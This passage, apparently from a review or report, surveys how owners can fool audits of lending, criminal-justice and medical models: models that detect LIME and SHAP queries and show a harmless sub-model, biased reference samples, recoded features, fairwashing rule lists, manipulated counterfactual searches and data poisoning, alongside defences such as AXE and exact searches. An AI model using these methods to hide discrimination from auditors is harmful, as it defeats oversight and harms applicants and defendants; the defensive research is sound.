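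The measurement deletes the parts of the scan that the map ranks highest, step by step, and records how fast the model's confidence falls. A faithful map should produce a steep drop and therefore a small area under the confidence curve. The result depended on how the parts were removed. When Poolpol and colleagues painted them black, a random ranking scored 0.355 and the best method 0.346, almost the same. When they instead blocked the parts inside the network's computation, the random ranking scored 0.512 and the best methods 0.336. One method, HiResCAM, was no better than random in the first test (0.358) but clearly better in the second (0.417).

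The top two methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, also swapped places between tests, but their margins of error overlap, so the results don't clearly favor either one. The classifier was mediocre, with an accuracy of 57% on 116 test scans, and a stronger one might give different rankings. It is harder to dismiss the problem that a map can look right but misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Poolpol and colleagues warn that clinicians tend to judge a map by whether it highlights plausible signs of disease, which doesn't show whether the model used them.

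For a hospital today, this is probably the larger problem, because it requires no attacker and can affect any scan. Better methods will not remove it entirely, because no attribution method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements, according to a proof that Sarpong and Commey cite.

Deletion tests would catch some deliberate manipulation. If a heatmap highlights only the border, and blocking the border leaves the diagnosis unchanged, the map is wrong. A backdoored model would pass, because its maps are normal on every scan without the trigger. For the corner-pixel model, the result depends on the replacement colour. Painting the corner black changes nothing, since it was already black, so the test exposes the false map. Painting it white raises the score so much that the map appears correct in marking the corner as the most important pixel in the scan.

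## LIME and SHAP in audits of credit and criminal-justice models

In an audit of a lending model or a tool that predicts reoffending, the likely attacker is the model's owner, who may try to deceive the auditor. A lender may want to keep a profitable model in use, and a company that sells risk scores to courts may want to keep its customers. The owner knows everything about the model, while the auditor may have only a query interface, some records and a standard explainer such as LIME or SHAP.

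### Recognising the auditor's queries

LIME and SHAP query a model with altered records, many of which fall outside the distribution of real data, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. A model owner who can recognise these records can return different outputs for them than for real cases.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a model of the form

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise,

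where f is a discriminatory model, ψ is a harmless one, and a detector trained on real and altered records switches between them. Real applicants get the discriminatory decision. The explainer mostly receives outputs of the harmless model, so the explanation describes that model instead. Volkswagen's cars did something similar in the emissions scandal, which Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, cite as a warning to auditors: they detected test conditions and temporarily complied with the rules.

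Slack and colleagues used three datasets. COMPAS, which the news organisation ProPublica collected to examine a commercial risk score of that name, covers 6,172 defendants in Florida. Communities and Crime covers 1,994 US communities, and the task is to predict whether violent crime is above the median. German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants. The discriminatory model used only race in the first two datasets and only gender in the third. The harmless model used one or two made-up features unrelated to race as decoys in the first two datasets, and loan payments relative to income as the decoy in German Credit.

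The table gives the share of held-out records on which race or gender lost first place in the explanation.

| Data | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | not tested |

With one decoy, LIME ranked race or gender second or third about as often as any other feature. With two decoys, it ranked the decoys first and second for nearly every record, and race third about as often as the other features. An auditor who read LIME's top three features would therefore have had no reason to single out race. The paper's introduction states that neither explainer flagged the sensitive feature as important for any test record. That is roughly right for LIME but not for SHAP, which still ranked race first for 16% of COMPAS defendants with one decoy and 33% with two.

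An auditor could also have caught these models without an explainer. The COMPAS model rated every African-American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk, which a count of decisions by race would show. False explanations are more useful to a model's owner when people already know about a gap between groups but dispute its cause.

### Why LIME is easier to fool

SHAP is harder to fool than LIME because of local accuracy, which requires its attributions to add up to the difference between the prediction for a person and the prediction for a reference record. Suppose a model has ten features, race alone decides real cases, and the detector perfectly separates real records from artificial ones. A defendant gets a 1, while the reference record and every artificial mixture of the two get a 0, so the ten attributions must add up to 1. The prediction changes only when the last of the defendant's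 values is added. SHAP averages over all orders of adding them, and each feature is last equally often, so each gets 0.1, including race. If the harmless model had also given this defendant a 1, the feature it uses would have received the full attribution and race none. The attack therefore works best on people for whom the harmless and discriminatory models agree.

LIME doesn't require its linear model to match the real prediction for the record being explained, and one real record has little effect on the fit among thousands of altered copies. In a COMPAS example from Slack and colleagues, the LIME weight for race went from −0.42 before the attack to 0 afterwards, while the weight for the decoy feature went from 0 to 0.42.

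Slack and colleagues also varied the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of altered records it flags with the share of flagged records that were actually altered. A perfect score is 1. Race kept appearing in LIME's explanations until the score reached about 0.8, when LIME failed almost completely. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but gradually, and only a very accurate detector hid race completely. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on COMPAS and found nearly the same pattern.

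A rough calculation suggests why LIME fails so suddenly. If the detector identifies a fraction q of the altered copies, a linear model fitted to the outputs gives race a weight of about 1 − q and the decoy a weight of about q. Race ranks first until q passes one half, and then the decoy overtakes it for almost every record at once. SHAP's results depend more on the individual, so its failures accumulate slowly.

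Fooling SHAP also changes some of the decisions the owner wanted from the discriminatory model. SHAP's artificial records keep some of the person's real values, which probably makes them harder to tell from real records, so the detector mistakes some real records for artificial ones and sends them to the harmless model. The LIME attack reproduced the discriminatory model's decisions on 100% of held-out records, while the SHAP attack reproduced 91% on COMPAS, 80% on German Credit and 75% on Communities and Crime. A misdirected record can still get the same decision by chance. If that happens half the time, the 25% disagreement on Communities and Crime means that the harmless model handled about half of the real communities. The perfect result for SHAP on that dataset may therefore partly reflect a model that actually relied less on race.

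A model owner trying to fool an audit has to guess which explainer the auditor will use, but not its settings. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and models built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. Changing LIME's distance measure or the number of reference points in SHAP had little effect on the attacks. An auditor therefore gains some protection by running both methods and not announcing them in advance.

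### Choosing the reference records

An owner can also falsify SHAP values without changing the model. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit that has already found a gap between men's and women's outcomes. The company replies that the model doesn't use gender and that other, legitimate features explain the gap. In one example, an employer is hiring for a job that involves heavy lifting, where height and muscle mass are relevant and differ between the sexes.

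To check, the auditor computes

Φₛ = average of φₛ(x, z) over women x and men z,

where φₛ(x, z) is gender's Shapley value when the auditor explains x with z as the reference. Summed over all the features, these averages equal the gap in average output. A large value for gender means that the model uses it directly, and the auditor would then block the model.

Citing privacy, the company hands over only a sample of records from each group. Small samples are normal here, since the SHAP software itself draws 100 reference records when a dataset is larger than that. The company picks the women at random but draws the men with unequal probabilities ω, chosen in essence to minimise

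|Σ ωⱼ · φₛ(zⱼ)| + λ · W,

where φₛ(zⱼ) is gender's average Shapley value with man j as the reference and W is the distance between the model's outputs on the biased sample and on all men. A larger λ gives a more representative sample and a smaller reduction in gender's apparent importance.

Choosing which men to use as references would achieve nothing in a model that adds up its features, as the toy loan model does. Gender differs by one unit between every woman and every man, so its Shapley value is the same whichever men the company picks. The attack works only if gender matters more for some people than for others in the model. Suppose gender's Shapley value is −0.4 with half of the men as references and 0 with the other half. A fair sample gives −0.2, but the company can get 0 by drawing only from the second half. If both halves have the same distribution of scores, an auditor who compares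 only scores will find nothing unusual.

Laberge and colleagues ran 46 such attacks with samples of 200 records. The sensitive feature's SHAP value shrank by a median of about 90% on COMPAS and a bank-marketing dataset, and about 50% on Communities and Crime and on Adult Income, which uses 1994 US census records. The simulated auditor's two standard statistical tests consistently failed to detect the biased samples. They wrongly flagged between 3.8% and 5% of unbiased samples, as expected at the chosen threshold.

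### Changing how a feature is encoded

Even if the auditor chooses which people to examine, the model's owner may still choose how their data is represented. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) keep the model fixed and change only the data that the explainer receives, for example by replacing exact ages with age bands. For one person in ACS Income, a dataset of 46,144 people in Virginia, this moved age from the most important feature to the fifth most important.

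In the loan model, suppose the lender puts all debts from 0 to 1 into one band and represents them by the midpoint, 0.5. The refused applicant's debt of 1 becomes 0.5, which equals the average, so its SHAP value falls from −1.5 to 0. But the applicant's score also rises from −1 to 0.5, which would mean approval, so the new explanation no longer fits the refusal.

Hwang and colleagues measure fidelity, the share of explanations that still add up to the original decision. On ACS Income, a search over possible age bands lowered the average rank of age while keeping fidelity at 88.6% or higher. Race was easier to hide. On a public health insurance dataset, putting Black and white people in one category and everyone else in another brought the importance of race close to zero, with fidelity at 98%.

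They also report that age moved by up to 20 places, but those results come from models retrained on the new bands, so they show how sensitive SHAP is to encoding, not how an owner can change the explanation of a fixed model.

This attack is hard to prosecute as fraud because analysts group ages and merge small categories for ordinary reasons. An auditor with the raw records and the preparation code can undo the grouping, but in Hwang and colleagues' scenario the auditor gets only the prepared data.

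### Shuffling the scores

The attacks described so far require the owner's knowledge of the model or data. *A Simple Scoring Function to Fool SHAP* (Yuan and Dasgupta, 2023) proposed a rule that adapts any scoring function without access to the underlying data. *The Unseen Hand* (Khan and Khan, 2026) extends the idea to an attacker, such as a reseller or someone who controls the reporting software, who sees only the scores and each person's protected attribute.

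The attacker ranks people by score and repeatedly swaps the scores of adjacent people from different groups, with a set probability and always in favour of the same group. The list of scores stays the same, but some now belong to different people. One version of the attack was tested on a logistic regression model that predicts diabetes, using a dataset of 520 patients in Bangladesh. It cut the difference between men's and women's rates of positive predictions from 0.47 to 0.04, and the SHAP value for gender fell to effectively zero.

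The evidence for lending is weaker. On German Credit, the attack cut the gap for logistic regression from 0.09 to 0.01 at one setting, but for a neural network it mostly widened the gap. Khan and Khan show the drop in SHAP values only for the diabetes data. Even there, improving one fairness measure worsened another, with the average difference in error rates between the groups going from 0.03 to −0.23. An auditor who calculated several measures might have noticed this change.

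Shuffling also changes individual predictions, so it is closer to falsifying records than to falsifying an explanation. If the lender shuffles only the scores it shows the auditor, those scores won't match the decisions applicants received. An auditor who can get those decisions independently, for instance from applicants' letters, can check for the mismatch.

### Substitute models

An owner can skip LIME and SHAP altogether and offer a simple model as the explanation. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, automated the search for a flattering one. Their program looks for short lists of if-then rules that minimise

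(1 − β) · error + β · unfairness + λ · K,

where error is the share of decisions on which the rules disagree with the real model, unfairness is the difference in favourable outcomes between two groups, and K is the number of rules. Raising β makes the rules look fairer but less faithful. The program produces up to 50 candidates per run, and the owner picks the most convenient.

Aïvodji and colleagues imagine a group of people who sue over their treatment by a model. On Adult Income, the model's unfairness for this group was 0.13. The rule list chosen to explain the model agreed with 90.8% of its decisions and had an unfairness of 0.058. On the ProPublica data, the model's unfairness was 0.17 and the rule list's was 0.080, but the rule list agreed with only 74.8% of the model's decisions.

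Requiring high fidelity would help less than it seems to. If women make up a third of the people assessed, the rules can raise women's apparent rate of favourable outcomes by 7.2 percentage points, the reduction on Adult Income, by misstating the outcome for 7.2% of women, or 2.4% of everyone. A rule list could in principle be almost 98% faithful and still make the model look that much fairer. Because the errors would all concern women, the auditor should measure fidelity separately for each group.

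Explanations for individuals are even easier to fake, because the rules have to match only one decision and be fair among only a few similar people. With the highest β, for every refused woman it considered in the Adult Income group, the program found a rule list that agreed with her refusal and showed no unfairness among people similar to her.

Aïvodji and colleagues found that the rule lists fitted to whole groups were slightly less faithful for people outside those groups. An auditor can therefore test the explanation on new complainants. But this may not expose a well-made substitute, because a simplification made in good faith also tends to fit new data less well.

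These experiments measured rankings and fidelity and ran statistical tests. They didn't show the false explanations to human auditors, so it remains uncertain how often an experienced auditor would accept them. A regulator might well question a rule list that gets a quarter of the decisions wrong, but would have less reason to question a SHAP chart that ranks gender sixth.

### Keeping the explainer to realistic data

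If a model's owner can recognise the explainer's queries because they are unrealistic, the obvious countermeasure is to make them realistic. Slack and colleagues' sensitivity analysis indirectly supports this. When the detector could not tell altered records from real ones, both LIME and SHAP listed race in their explanations.

An auditor with enough data can use a version of SHAP that accounts for dependencies between features by conditioning on the known ones, but the model's owner may be able to exploit errors in how those dependencies are estimated. Laberge and colleagues' attack on the reference data applies only to versions of SHAP that ignore the dependencies. They leave extending it to the conditional versions for future work, so there is no evidence yet that those versions are safe from it.

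Realistic data also makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose a model uses only race, and postcode predicts race perfectly. SHAP then divides the attribution equally between them, and it would give exactly the same explanation for a model that uses only postcode. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the explanation whether the lender used race directly, and a lender that did can say that postcode was responsible. Using realistic data also does not protect against misleading age bands or substitute models.

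### Combining LIME and SHAP

SHLIME, which Chauhan and colleagues proposed in August 2025, multiplies each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. The auditor needs only query access and the computing time to run both methods. On COMPAS, SHLIME still identified race for more than 80% of records until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, after which the share declined gradually.

However, Chauhan and colleagues tested it only against models built to fool LIME or SHAP separately. They acknowledge that a fair test needs an attacker who targets the combination. Multiplying the values is also a weakness, because if an attack drives race's LIME value to zero, the product is zero however large the SHAP value is. Two negative values multiply to a positive one, which hides the direction of the effect. Chauhan and colleagues assume that SHAP values lie between 0 and 1, but they can be negative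 or larger than 1, as the −1.5 for debt in the loan example shows. Reporting both explanations side by side would avoid these problems and show where the explanations disagree.

### Checking explanations against real records

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) describes AXE, a check that judges an explanation without creating artificial records. AXE takes the features the explanation ranks highest and finds the real people most similar, on those features alone, to the person whose decision is being explained. It then predicts the model's decision for that person from the decisions the similar people received. If the explanation is right, this prediction should usually be correct.

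Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on ten models that use the attack of Slack and colleagues. For each model, they compared a true explanation, which named race or gender, with a false one, which named a decoy feature. The true explanations scored between 0.955 and 1.000 and the false ones between 0.680 and 0.765, so the true explanation scored higher in all ten cases. Two older checks, which alter a record's features and measure how much the output changes, failed in half of their 20 combined tests. The attack misleads them for the same reason it misleads LIME and SHAP.

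The auditor needs genuine records, the model's decisions on them, and at least one alternative explanation to compare. The test also used the easiest possible models, since a feature that determines every decision by itself predicts the decisions almost perfectly. A more careful owner might choose a decoy closely related to race. If a postcode feature matched race for 95% of people, an explanation that named postcode would score about 0.95, nearly the same as the true explanation.

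AXE also depends on the records being representative and honestly encoded. Rawal and colleagues tested it only against the attack of Slack and colleagues, not against biased samples or merged categories.

### Testing the audit sample

In work that first appeared in July 2025, Lafargue and colleagues address the sampling problem. They distinguish the auditor, who sees only the sample that the owner provides, from a supervisory authority that can obtain the full dataset and check whether the sample is representative. They measure fairness with the disparate impact ratio, which divides the lower group's rate of favourable outcomes by the higher group's. Regulators often treat 0.8 as the minimum. The study does not involve SHAP, but an owner who can bias a sample to change this ratio can also bias one to change SHAP explanations.

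The authority compares the sample with the full data using seven tests. Some use only decisions and group membership, while others also use the remaining features. The simulated owner knows the tests and tries 100 samples at each fairness level. The table shows the highest ratio that passed all seven tests on five of the seven datasets.

| Data | True ratio | Sample of 10% | Sample of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
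| Adult Income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Income, a separate US dataset | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Public health insurance | 0.32 | 0.35 | no improvement |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The tests work well when an unfair model is far from the threshold and favourable outcomes are common, but they are much less effective when the true ratio is already close to 0.8. The bank-fraud data is also an exception, because only about 1% of cases are positive and the owner can shift the ratio by changing very few records. Larger samples leave less room for manipulation. Even the 10% samples contained 500 records for Adult Income and 2,000 for the other datasets, compared with 200 in the experiments of Laberge and colleagues.

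Lafargue and colleagues recommend that auditors not let the owner choose the sample. Drawing it at random from the full data prevents this kind of attack. The owner may object on privacy grounds, as the company does in Laberge and colleagues' scenario, and the auditor still has to confirm that the data is complete. Even a perfectly representative sample does not protect against a model that detects artificial queries.

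### Access to the model

An auditor who can inspect the model itself could run it on any records, use different explainers, and trace how the software turns raw data into features. A separate detector that switches between two models would also be easy to find in the code, although an owner could train one network to do the same job and leave no obvious switch. Owners are likely to resist giving this access to protect trade secrets, and Lafargue and colleagues note that researchers often regard it as unrealistic.

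An auditor who has only query access is safer using real records than artificial ones. The auditor can look for pairs of applicants who are nearly identical except for gender and compare the model's decisions. Since both applicants are real people, the detector has no artificial inputs to detect. Enough pairs are hard to find when a model uses dozens of features, and close matches may still differ in something that matters.

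Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that post-hoc explanations cannot certify that a model reasons fairly, however much researchers improve them. The attacks here support the slightly narrower conclusion that an explanation giving race no weight is weak evidence of fairness unless the auditor controls the data, the encoding and the choice of explainer. An explanation that gives race a large weight is still a good reason to investigate, because the model's owner has no motive to fake it.

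An auditor with full access to a model still can't tell whether the lender uses the same model on its customers. Cryptography offers a partial solution. The lender publishes a commitment, which fixes the model without revealing it, and attaches to each decision a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced that output, without disclosing the model's weights. The auditor needs proofs for real decisions as well as for the audit, and producing them for a large model can take a lot of computing power. The proofs would expose a lender that swapped models or shuffled the scores after the model had produced them, but not one that used the attack of Slack and colleagues, because that lender could truthfully prove that the same two-part model had produced the outputs for both the customers and the auditor.

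## Counterfactual advice to refused loan applicants

Auditors use LIME and SHAP reports to judge a lender's model, and a misleading SHAP chart can keep an unfair model in use, harming people who may never see the chart. A refused applicant uses a counterfactual to decide what to do next, and may spend months paying off debt because of it, so misleading advice harms the person who follows it. The applicant can only partly check the advice, because applying again shows whether it worked but not whether a much smaller change would have worked too.

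### How a search misses the cheaper answer

Wachter and colleagues proposed a search that minimises λ times the squared gap between the model's output and the desired output, plus the distance d(x, x′) between the applicant's real data x and the new input x′. Many programs do this by hill-climbing. They start at the applicant's data, make whichever small change reduces the total most, and repeat until no small change reduces it further.

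In the toy loan model, the score rises in the same direction everywhere, so the search can stop at only one point. A nonlinear model can have several such points, called local minima. Suppose a model uses only the length of the loan and approves terms of up to 12 months or at least 60. The probability of approval is lowest at 24 months and rises steadily on either side. If λ is large enough, the search changes a 23-month request to 12 months, a difference of 11. It changes a 25-month request to 60 months, a difference of 35, although 12 months was only 13 away.

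### Training a model to hide cheap advice

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained models so that the search for a counterfactual reaches different local minima from slightly different starting points. In their lending scenario, an auditor compares how much refused women and refused men would have to change, on average, to get the loan, and passes the model if the difference is small. To pass while giving men easier advice, a dishonest lender trains the model together with a small change to the input, δ. The search recommends large changes for both sexes when it starts from their real data, x, but much smaller changes for men when it starts from x + δ. In one illustration, δ adds half a year to a man's age. The lender applies δ when it advises men and leaves it out during the audit.

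Training has two stages. The first adjusts the model and δ together, so that the model stays accurate, δ stays small and the altered records of refused men come close to approval. The second keeps δ fixed and adjusts the model to minimise

error + average over men of d(x, A(x + δ)) + (average over women of d(x, A(x)) − average over men of d(x, A(x)))²,

where A(x) is the counterfactual that the search returns from x. The middle term makes the secret advice cheap, and the squared term makes the official advice look fair. The lender needs to know how A changes when the model's weights change. Slack and colleagues derive this from the fact that the slope of the search objective is zero where the search stops, so they need the search's answers but not its code.

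They attacked four hill-climbing methods: the original Wachter search; a sparse version that favours changing few features; a prototype-guided search, which steers the counterfactual towards typical approved cases; and DiCE, which returns several different counterfactuals, from which they kept the closest. The models were neural networks trained on two datasets from the previous section. In Communities and Crime, the disadvantaged group was majority-Black communities, and the favourable outcome was a prediction of low crime. In German Credit, the disadvantaged group was women.

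The first three columns of numbers give average recourse costs on Communities and Crime, measured from the real data. The ratios are the factors by which the cost fell for the favoured group.

| Search method | Majority-Black communities | Other communities | Others, with δ | Ratio | Ratio, German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20.1 | 1.8 |
| Sparse Wachter | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
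| Prototypes | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 | 4.5 | 2.0 |

Only one combination showed the twentyfold reduction. In the other seven, the reduction ranged from 1.8-fold to 4.5-fold. Slack and colleagues suggest that the attack works better on Communities and Crime because the search can use 99 features there, compared with 7 in German Credit. With DiCE, the gap between the groups was about 7 even without δ, which an auditor might well question.

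The German Credit results are weaker in other ways too. For sparse Wachter and prototypes, δ added up to more than two standard deviations across the features, which is not a small change. Some of the printed costs are also inconsistent. For prototypes, the paper reports a gap of 0.06 between women and men, but the two averages it gives differ by 3.47.

The manipulated models were nearly as accurate as normal ones. The largest loss was 3.3 percentage points, for sparse Wachter on Communities and Crime.

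### Changing where the search starts

Slack and colleagues tested several defences using the Wachter search on Communities and Crime. Starting the search from the average favourably classified case barely helped, and the secret advice still required 16.9 times less change. A random starting point cut the ratio to 4.3, and adding random noise to the applicant's data before the search cut it to 1.2. The noisy start also reduced the manipulated model's accuracy to 75.3%. An honest lender's model would not lose accuracy this way, because the auditor's choice of starting point does not affect a normally trained model.

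Letting the search change fewer features also protected against the attack. As the number of changeable features fell from 99 towards 59, the attack stopped producing advice that required only small changes, with little effect on accuracy. A network with a quarter of the parameters was also harder to manipulate, but accuracy dropped from about 80% to 72%.

As with LIME and SHAP, keeping the method secret may help the auditor, but Slack and colleagues did not test whether a model trained to fool one search method also fools another. They point out that regulators often publish their tests.

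### Proving that no cheaper advice exists

An auditor who could find the true minimum would defeat this attack. Let c(x) be the lowest possible cost for an applicant. Then

c(x) ≤ d(x, A(x + δ)),

because the secret advice is itself one of the options. An exact search from the real data would find something at least as cheap, wherever the lender had placed the local minima.

Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, find the smallest change to an application that would reverse the decision, for models that combine many decision trees, which are common in lending. Each tree tests features against thresholds, such as whether income is above a certain amount. The model treats all incomes between two neighbouring thresholds the same, so the search only has to choose an interval for each feature. A solver rules out whole groups of combinations until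 it has proved that nothing closer would change the decision. With 100 trees, the median time was about three seconds on both German Credit and a larger credit-card dataset. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), an index computed in advance can reduce this to milliseconds.

Khouna and colleagues cite earlier tests in which approximate searches found changes more than ten times larger than the minimum. They warn that these errors may unintentionally differ between applicants, so that some are advised to make nearly minimal changes and others to make larger changes than necessary.

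The nearest counterfactual can still be unrealistic. Only 68% of the optimal counterfactuals for German Credit passed a plausibility test based on how unusual they were. Requiring all of them to pass raised the median computation time to about 12 seconds. The method also doesn't cover neural networks, the only kind of model that Slack and colleagues attacked.

An exact search can also give similar applicants very different advice. In the loan-term example, an applicant who asked for 35 months gets the advice to choose 12, and one who asked for 37 gets the advice to choose 60. Both changes are 23 months, so an audit that compared only the size of the changes would find nothing wrong. *ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) proves that, for linear models, the advice its method gives two applicants never differs by more than their data do. The proof does not extend to the inputs of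 a neural network.

### Choosing a search that looks fair

A lender can influence an audit of recourse without manipulating the model. In *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, Cavus and Yardimci (2026) generated 3,357 counterfactuals using five datasets, three kinds of model and three search methods. One method picks the nearest real person with a favourable decision. Another starts from such a person and changes features one at a time to keep the advice short. The third, an evolutionary search, generates many candidates and balances several goals, including distance and plausibility.

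The extra distance that disadvantaged groups had to cover differed significantly between search methods (p = 0.014) but not between kinds of model (p = 0.058). The second result is close to the usual threshold of 0.05 and comes from only five datasets, so the kind of model may still matter. The evolutionary search brought the gap in distance close to zero on all five. Cavus and Yardimci suggest that a search restricted to real people can penalise groups with few examples in the data, whereas the evolutionary search does not.

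A lender could therefore report the evolutionary search's results to the auditor but give applicants advice from a program that needs less computation. The auditor should test the program that produces the applicants' advice.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can't change the model or the counterfactual search may still be able to add records to the training data. *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) studies this attack. The attacker takes refused applicants who are close to approval, asks for their counterfactuals, and adds invented applicants, labelled as refused, at or slightly beyond those points. Training on the enlarged dataset tends to move the decision boundary away from the real applicants.

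Suppose this changes the constant in the loan model from −1 to −1.5. The refused applicant's score falls from −1 to −1.5, and every change in the Euclidean advice grows by half. The recommended cut in debt, for example, goes from 0.21 to 0.32.

Artelt and colleagues measured cost as the sum of the absolute changes. The table shows how much the median cost rose on German Credit when the attack targeted everyone. FACE searches for a route through regions with many real records.

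| Search method | Poisoned records | Linear model | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest favourable record | 10% | 4.94 | 3.56 | 1.06 |
| DiCE | 10% | 7.59 | 4.90 | 1.93 |
| Prototypes | 20% | 8.33 | 6.05 | 0.38 |
| FACE | 40% | −0.91 | 2.35 | 2.36 |

Poisoning attacks on Prototypes and FACE needed more invented records, probably because these methods favour realistic counterfactuals. Attacks on one sex or race generally had smaller effects than attacks on everyone. Two standard outlier detectors missed more of the invented records than random guessing would have.

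Few outsiders could supply a tenth of a lender's records, which Artelt and colleagues describe as a relatively small amount of poison. A data broker or an employee might be able to. The attack also leaves traces, because moving the decision boundary away from refused applicants turns some approvals into refusals, and the model's accuracy falls as the amount of poison rises.

### Advice that fails after retraining

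Lenders update their models regularly, and an update can invalidate honest advice. *RobustX* (2025), which describes a software library for comparing counterfactual methods, illustrates this with two counterfactuals, one exactly on the decision boundary and one deeper inside the approved region. A slight shift of the boundary can invalidate the first. A search for the smallest change naturally ends on the boundary, so the advice that requires the least change from an applicant is also the most easily invalidated.

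The refused loan applicant's counterfactual, about (1.14, 1.07, 0.79), has a score of exactly 0. If the lender later lowers the constant from −1 to −1.1, an applicant who followed the advice would score −0.1 and be refused again. To allow for this shift, every recommended change would have to be 10% larger.

Turbal and colleagues calculate the necessary margin for all the models that fit the training data almost equally well. They approximate this set by an ellipsoid around the best model's weights θ, and require

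θ·x′ − √(2ε · x′ᵀH⁻¹x′) ≥ t,

where t is the score needed for approval, ε is how much worse than the best model a competing model may be, and H is the Hessian of the training objective, which measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights change. The square root is the most that any model in the ellipsoid can take off the applicant's score. A larger ε protects against more models but makes the advice more expensive.

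They tested neural networks on FICO, a lending dataset. When they retrained the network with different random seeds, their advice remained valid in every retrained model for all applicants, at an average distance of 3.53 from the applicant's original data. Advice from an earlier method, T:Rex, did so for 83% of applicants, at a distance of 3.12. Against models deliberately altered to disagree with the advice, their method's advice remained valid for all applicants at a distance of 5.06, and T:Rex's for none at 2.77. On this dataset, protection against ordinary retraining therefore required only a slightly larger change from applicants, while protection against the worst case nearly doubled it. On German Credit, both methods' advice remained valid for at least 97% of applicants in every test, at similar distances.

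The price of recourse also depends on which model changes the lender wants to guard against. If each of the loan model's three weights could move by 0.1 in the worst direction, the counterfactual's score would fall by about 0.30. If the three movements could total only 0.1, the score would fall by at most 0.11. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) gives an algorithm that finds the advice with the lowest price of recourse under limits of the second kind, and reports that this can reduce the price by several orders of magnitude.

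Sometimes no advice will get an applicant approved by every model a lender might use. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) considers lenders that might replace one kind of model with another, such as a neural network with a decision tree. Its algorithm repeatedly finds the best advice for a weighted mix of models, then gives more weight to those most likely to reject an applicant who follows it. But the models' approved regions may not overlap, or reaching the overlap may require larger changes than the applicant can make. In the experiments, requiring approval from a more diverse set of models could substantially reduce the success rate. A lender in this position could at least tell applicants that its advice is uncertain.

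### Repaying a debt and hiding it

Applicants can also undermine the advice by gaming the model. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes gaming, where a person's response changes only the prediction, from improvement, where it makes the real outcome better. Repaying a loan is usually improvement, while concealing one is gaming.

Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least an 85% chance of repaying. It refuses applicants with a debt of 1, because only 70% of them would repay, but 90% of applicants with a debt of 2/3 would repay. The lender has 100 existing customers with a debt of 2/3 and advises 100 refused applicants to cut their debt by a third.

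| What the 100 applicants do | New customers who repay | Repayment rate at a recorded debt of 2/3 | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pay off a third | 90 | 90% | Approved |
| Half pay, half conceal | 80 | 85% | Just approved |
| All conceal a third | 70 | 80% | Refused |

The example assumes that people who pay off debt become as reliable as others at the lower debt level. If more than half conceal their debt instead, the retrained model refuses everyone at that level, including applicants who honestly paid theirs off. The lender loses money on the defaults, and the people who gamed the model may already have their loans by the time it starts refusing others.

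Counterfactual advice can encourage applicants to raise their score without reducing their risk of default. A search that minimises the applicant's effort will often recommend whatever is easiest to change, which may have little to do with that risk. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of opening dummy credit-card accounts to raise a credit score.

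*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema et al., 2025) simulates what happens when applicants follow counterfactual advice and the decision-maker retrains its model on the results. In a college-admissions setting based on real grades, the acceptance rate among people who had followed ordinary counterfactual advice fell by nearly 80%. König and colleagues had deliberately made it easier to change a symptom of ability than a cause, so the result shows how badly the advice can fail but doesn't estimate how often it fails.

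The method in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) recommends the easiest action that would probably make the applicant qualified, rather than the easiest one that would change the model's decision. Acceptance rates did not fall with this method. To use it, the lender needs to know what causes people to repay, which it may not be able to learn from ordinary lending data.

Applicants who really improve can also still be rejected. König and colleagues constructed an example in which 55% of people with a degree are qualified for a job. Rejected applicants who then earn a degree are less independent on average, and only about 18% of them are qualified. If they make up a fifth of the data for the next model, that model rejects everyone with their profile, including people who had the degree from the start.

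Avasarala and colleagues try to anticipate these reactions by retraining a linear model until people's responses no longer change it. The model stopped changing within a few rounds on data from 30,000 credit-card clients in Taiwan, but it kept changing on a partly synthetic loan dataset when applicants responded strongly. The Taiwan experiment used scores from a logistic regression as the true outcome, so it can't show whether the method would have reduced real defaults.

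More simply, the lender could honour its advice for a fixed period, even if the model changes. This would protect people who have already paid off debt. It would also protect those who had hidden theirs, so the lender would have to ask for evidence of repayment, such as a statement from the other creditor.

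## Legal duties to explain decisions

Lenders often must explain why they refused credit, because the European Union and the United States both require an explanation for many credit decisions. These rules help determine who receives an explanation and how detailed it is, so they also affect what an attacker can learn from it.

### A phone contract in Vienna

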